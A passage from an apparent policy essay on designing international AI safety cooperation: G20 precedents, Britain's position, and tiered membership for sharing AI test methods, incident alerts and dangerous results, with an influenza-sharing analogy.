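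The American host probably influenced the Carolina text as much as the number of countries did, so the text doesn't prove that every G20 agreement must be weak. But large summits without such a host have also produced weak texts. An opinion article in Mint, *With China and the US locked in an AI race*, dismisses the declaration from the February 2026 New Delhi summit as something dozens of countries could sign without changing anything.

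Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. In a speech reported in ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026), he said that small working groups agreed principles that each country then implemented. The G20 set up four such groups, each led jointly by a rich country and an emerging economy. In 2009 it also built on an existing institution. It expanded the Financial Stability Forum, a small technical body of mostly rich countries founded ten years earlier, to include every G20 member, and renamed it the Financial Stability Board.

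Conditions were easier in one respect in 2008, because banks were failing in several of the member countries at once and governments badly wanted one another's help. Washington now needs foreign cooperation less, because most of the leading AI developers are American. According to a Politico analysis, retold by the Greek news site Enikos.gr under the heading of a "coalition of the willing", Britain must reconcile American reservations with Chinese ambitions.

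The Armenian site Mitk.am reports that Burnham's government worried in September that signing formal agreements could alienate the White House. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who represents Britain in UN work on AI, feared instead that France, Canada and the EU would push Britain aside if they could. If the full G20 cannot agree, Britain may have to choose between a weak text with the United States and a stronger one without it.

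### Can each task have its own membership?

An arrangement could have a large membership for some of its work and a small one for the rest. Anyone could use the test methods, every government and affected company could receive short incident alerts, and only a small group of trusted testers could see dangerous results. Buchanan's reasoning supports this, because leaks of some kinds of material would do much more harm than leaks of others.

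In the example of the five invented developers, the first three could go on exchanging full details among themselves while all five send short alerts to everyone. If the first three still report 80 per cent of their incidents and the other two report 60 per cent, the alerts cover 75 per cent of all incidents, compared with 60 per cent for the original club. The wider audience might make the first three more cautious, but they would have to cut their reporting from 80 to below 60 per cent before the new scheme covered less than the old one.

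For test methods, a large group can comment while a small committee does the editing, which more or less removes the trade-off between a small and a large membership. The remaining drawback is that comments from a larger group take time to consider.

Sharing alerts widely but keeping results within an inner group leaves part of the trade-off in place. Somebody has to separate the warning from the dangerous details, and the inner group will usually do it because it has the logs. It may withhold an embarrassing fact by calling it sensitive, as a company might when choosing what to put in the Paris Call's repository. Outsiders who distrusted a small club would have the same reason to distrust the inner group, even if they received its alerts.

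Separate memberships also make it harder for governments to trade concessions on one subject for benefits on another. Koremenos and her colleagues expect governments to put several subjects into one agreement when they have trouble enforcing promises or dividing the gains. A country might agree to inspections because it wants access to unreleased models. If the country already receives alerts and test methods without conditions, the inner group has less to offer in return.

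Influenza virus sharing shows how this can go wrong. For decades, countries sent samples to laboratories in a World Health Organization network, and companies used them to make vaccines. Many countries supplied samples, but few had access to the vaccines. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of the dangerous H5N1 strain because it expected the vaccines to go mainly to richer countries. In 2011, after four years of negotiation, governments adopted a framework under which manufacturers that use the network help fund it and commit to providing vaccines or other help in a pandemic.

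A wide alert system could lose its contributors in the same way. If a country reports an attack and a closed group of testers uses its evidence to build a defence, the country will expect to get the defence. The group can keep the attack log secret and still promise to send the defence to everyone who reported the attack.

The inner group could also let an outside auditor see what it withheld. The wider group would need to choose the auditor, who would have no power to publish dangerous details but would have a clear right to say that the inner group had hidden something without good reason. The auditor might leak, but that risk is small compared with the risk of admitting every government that wants reassurance.

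Small institutes would still struggle to take part in three groups, each with its own meetings, forms and security rules, because a team of ten cannot attend everything. If the wide groups meet often and decide little, the countries they were meant to include will send junior staff or stop coming. A single secretariat, incident form and application for all the groups would reduce the workload, even if different participants received different material.
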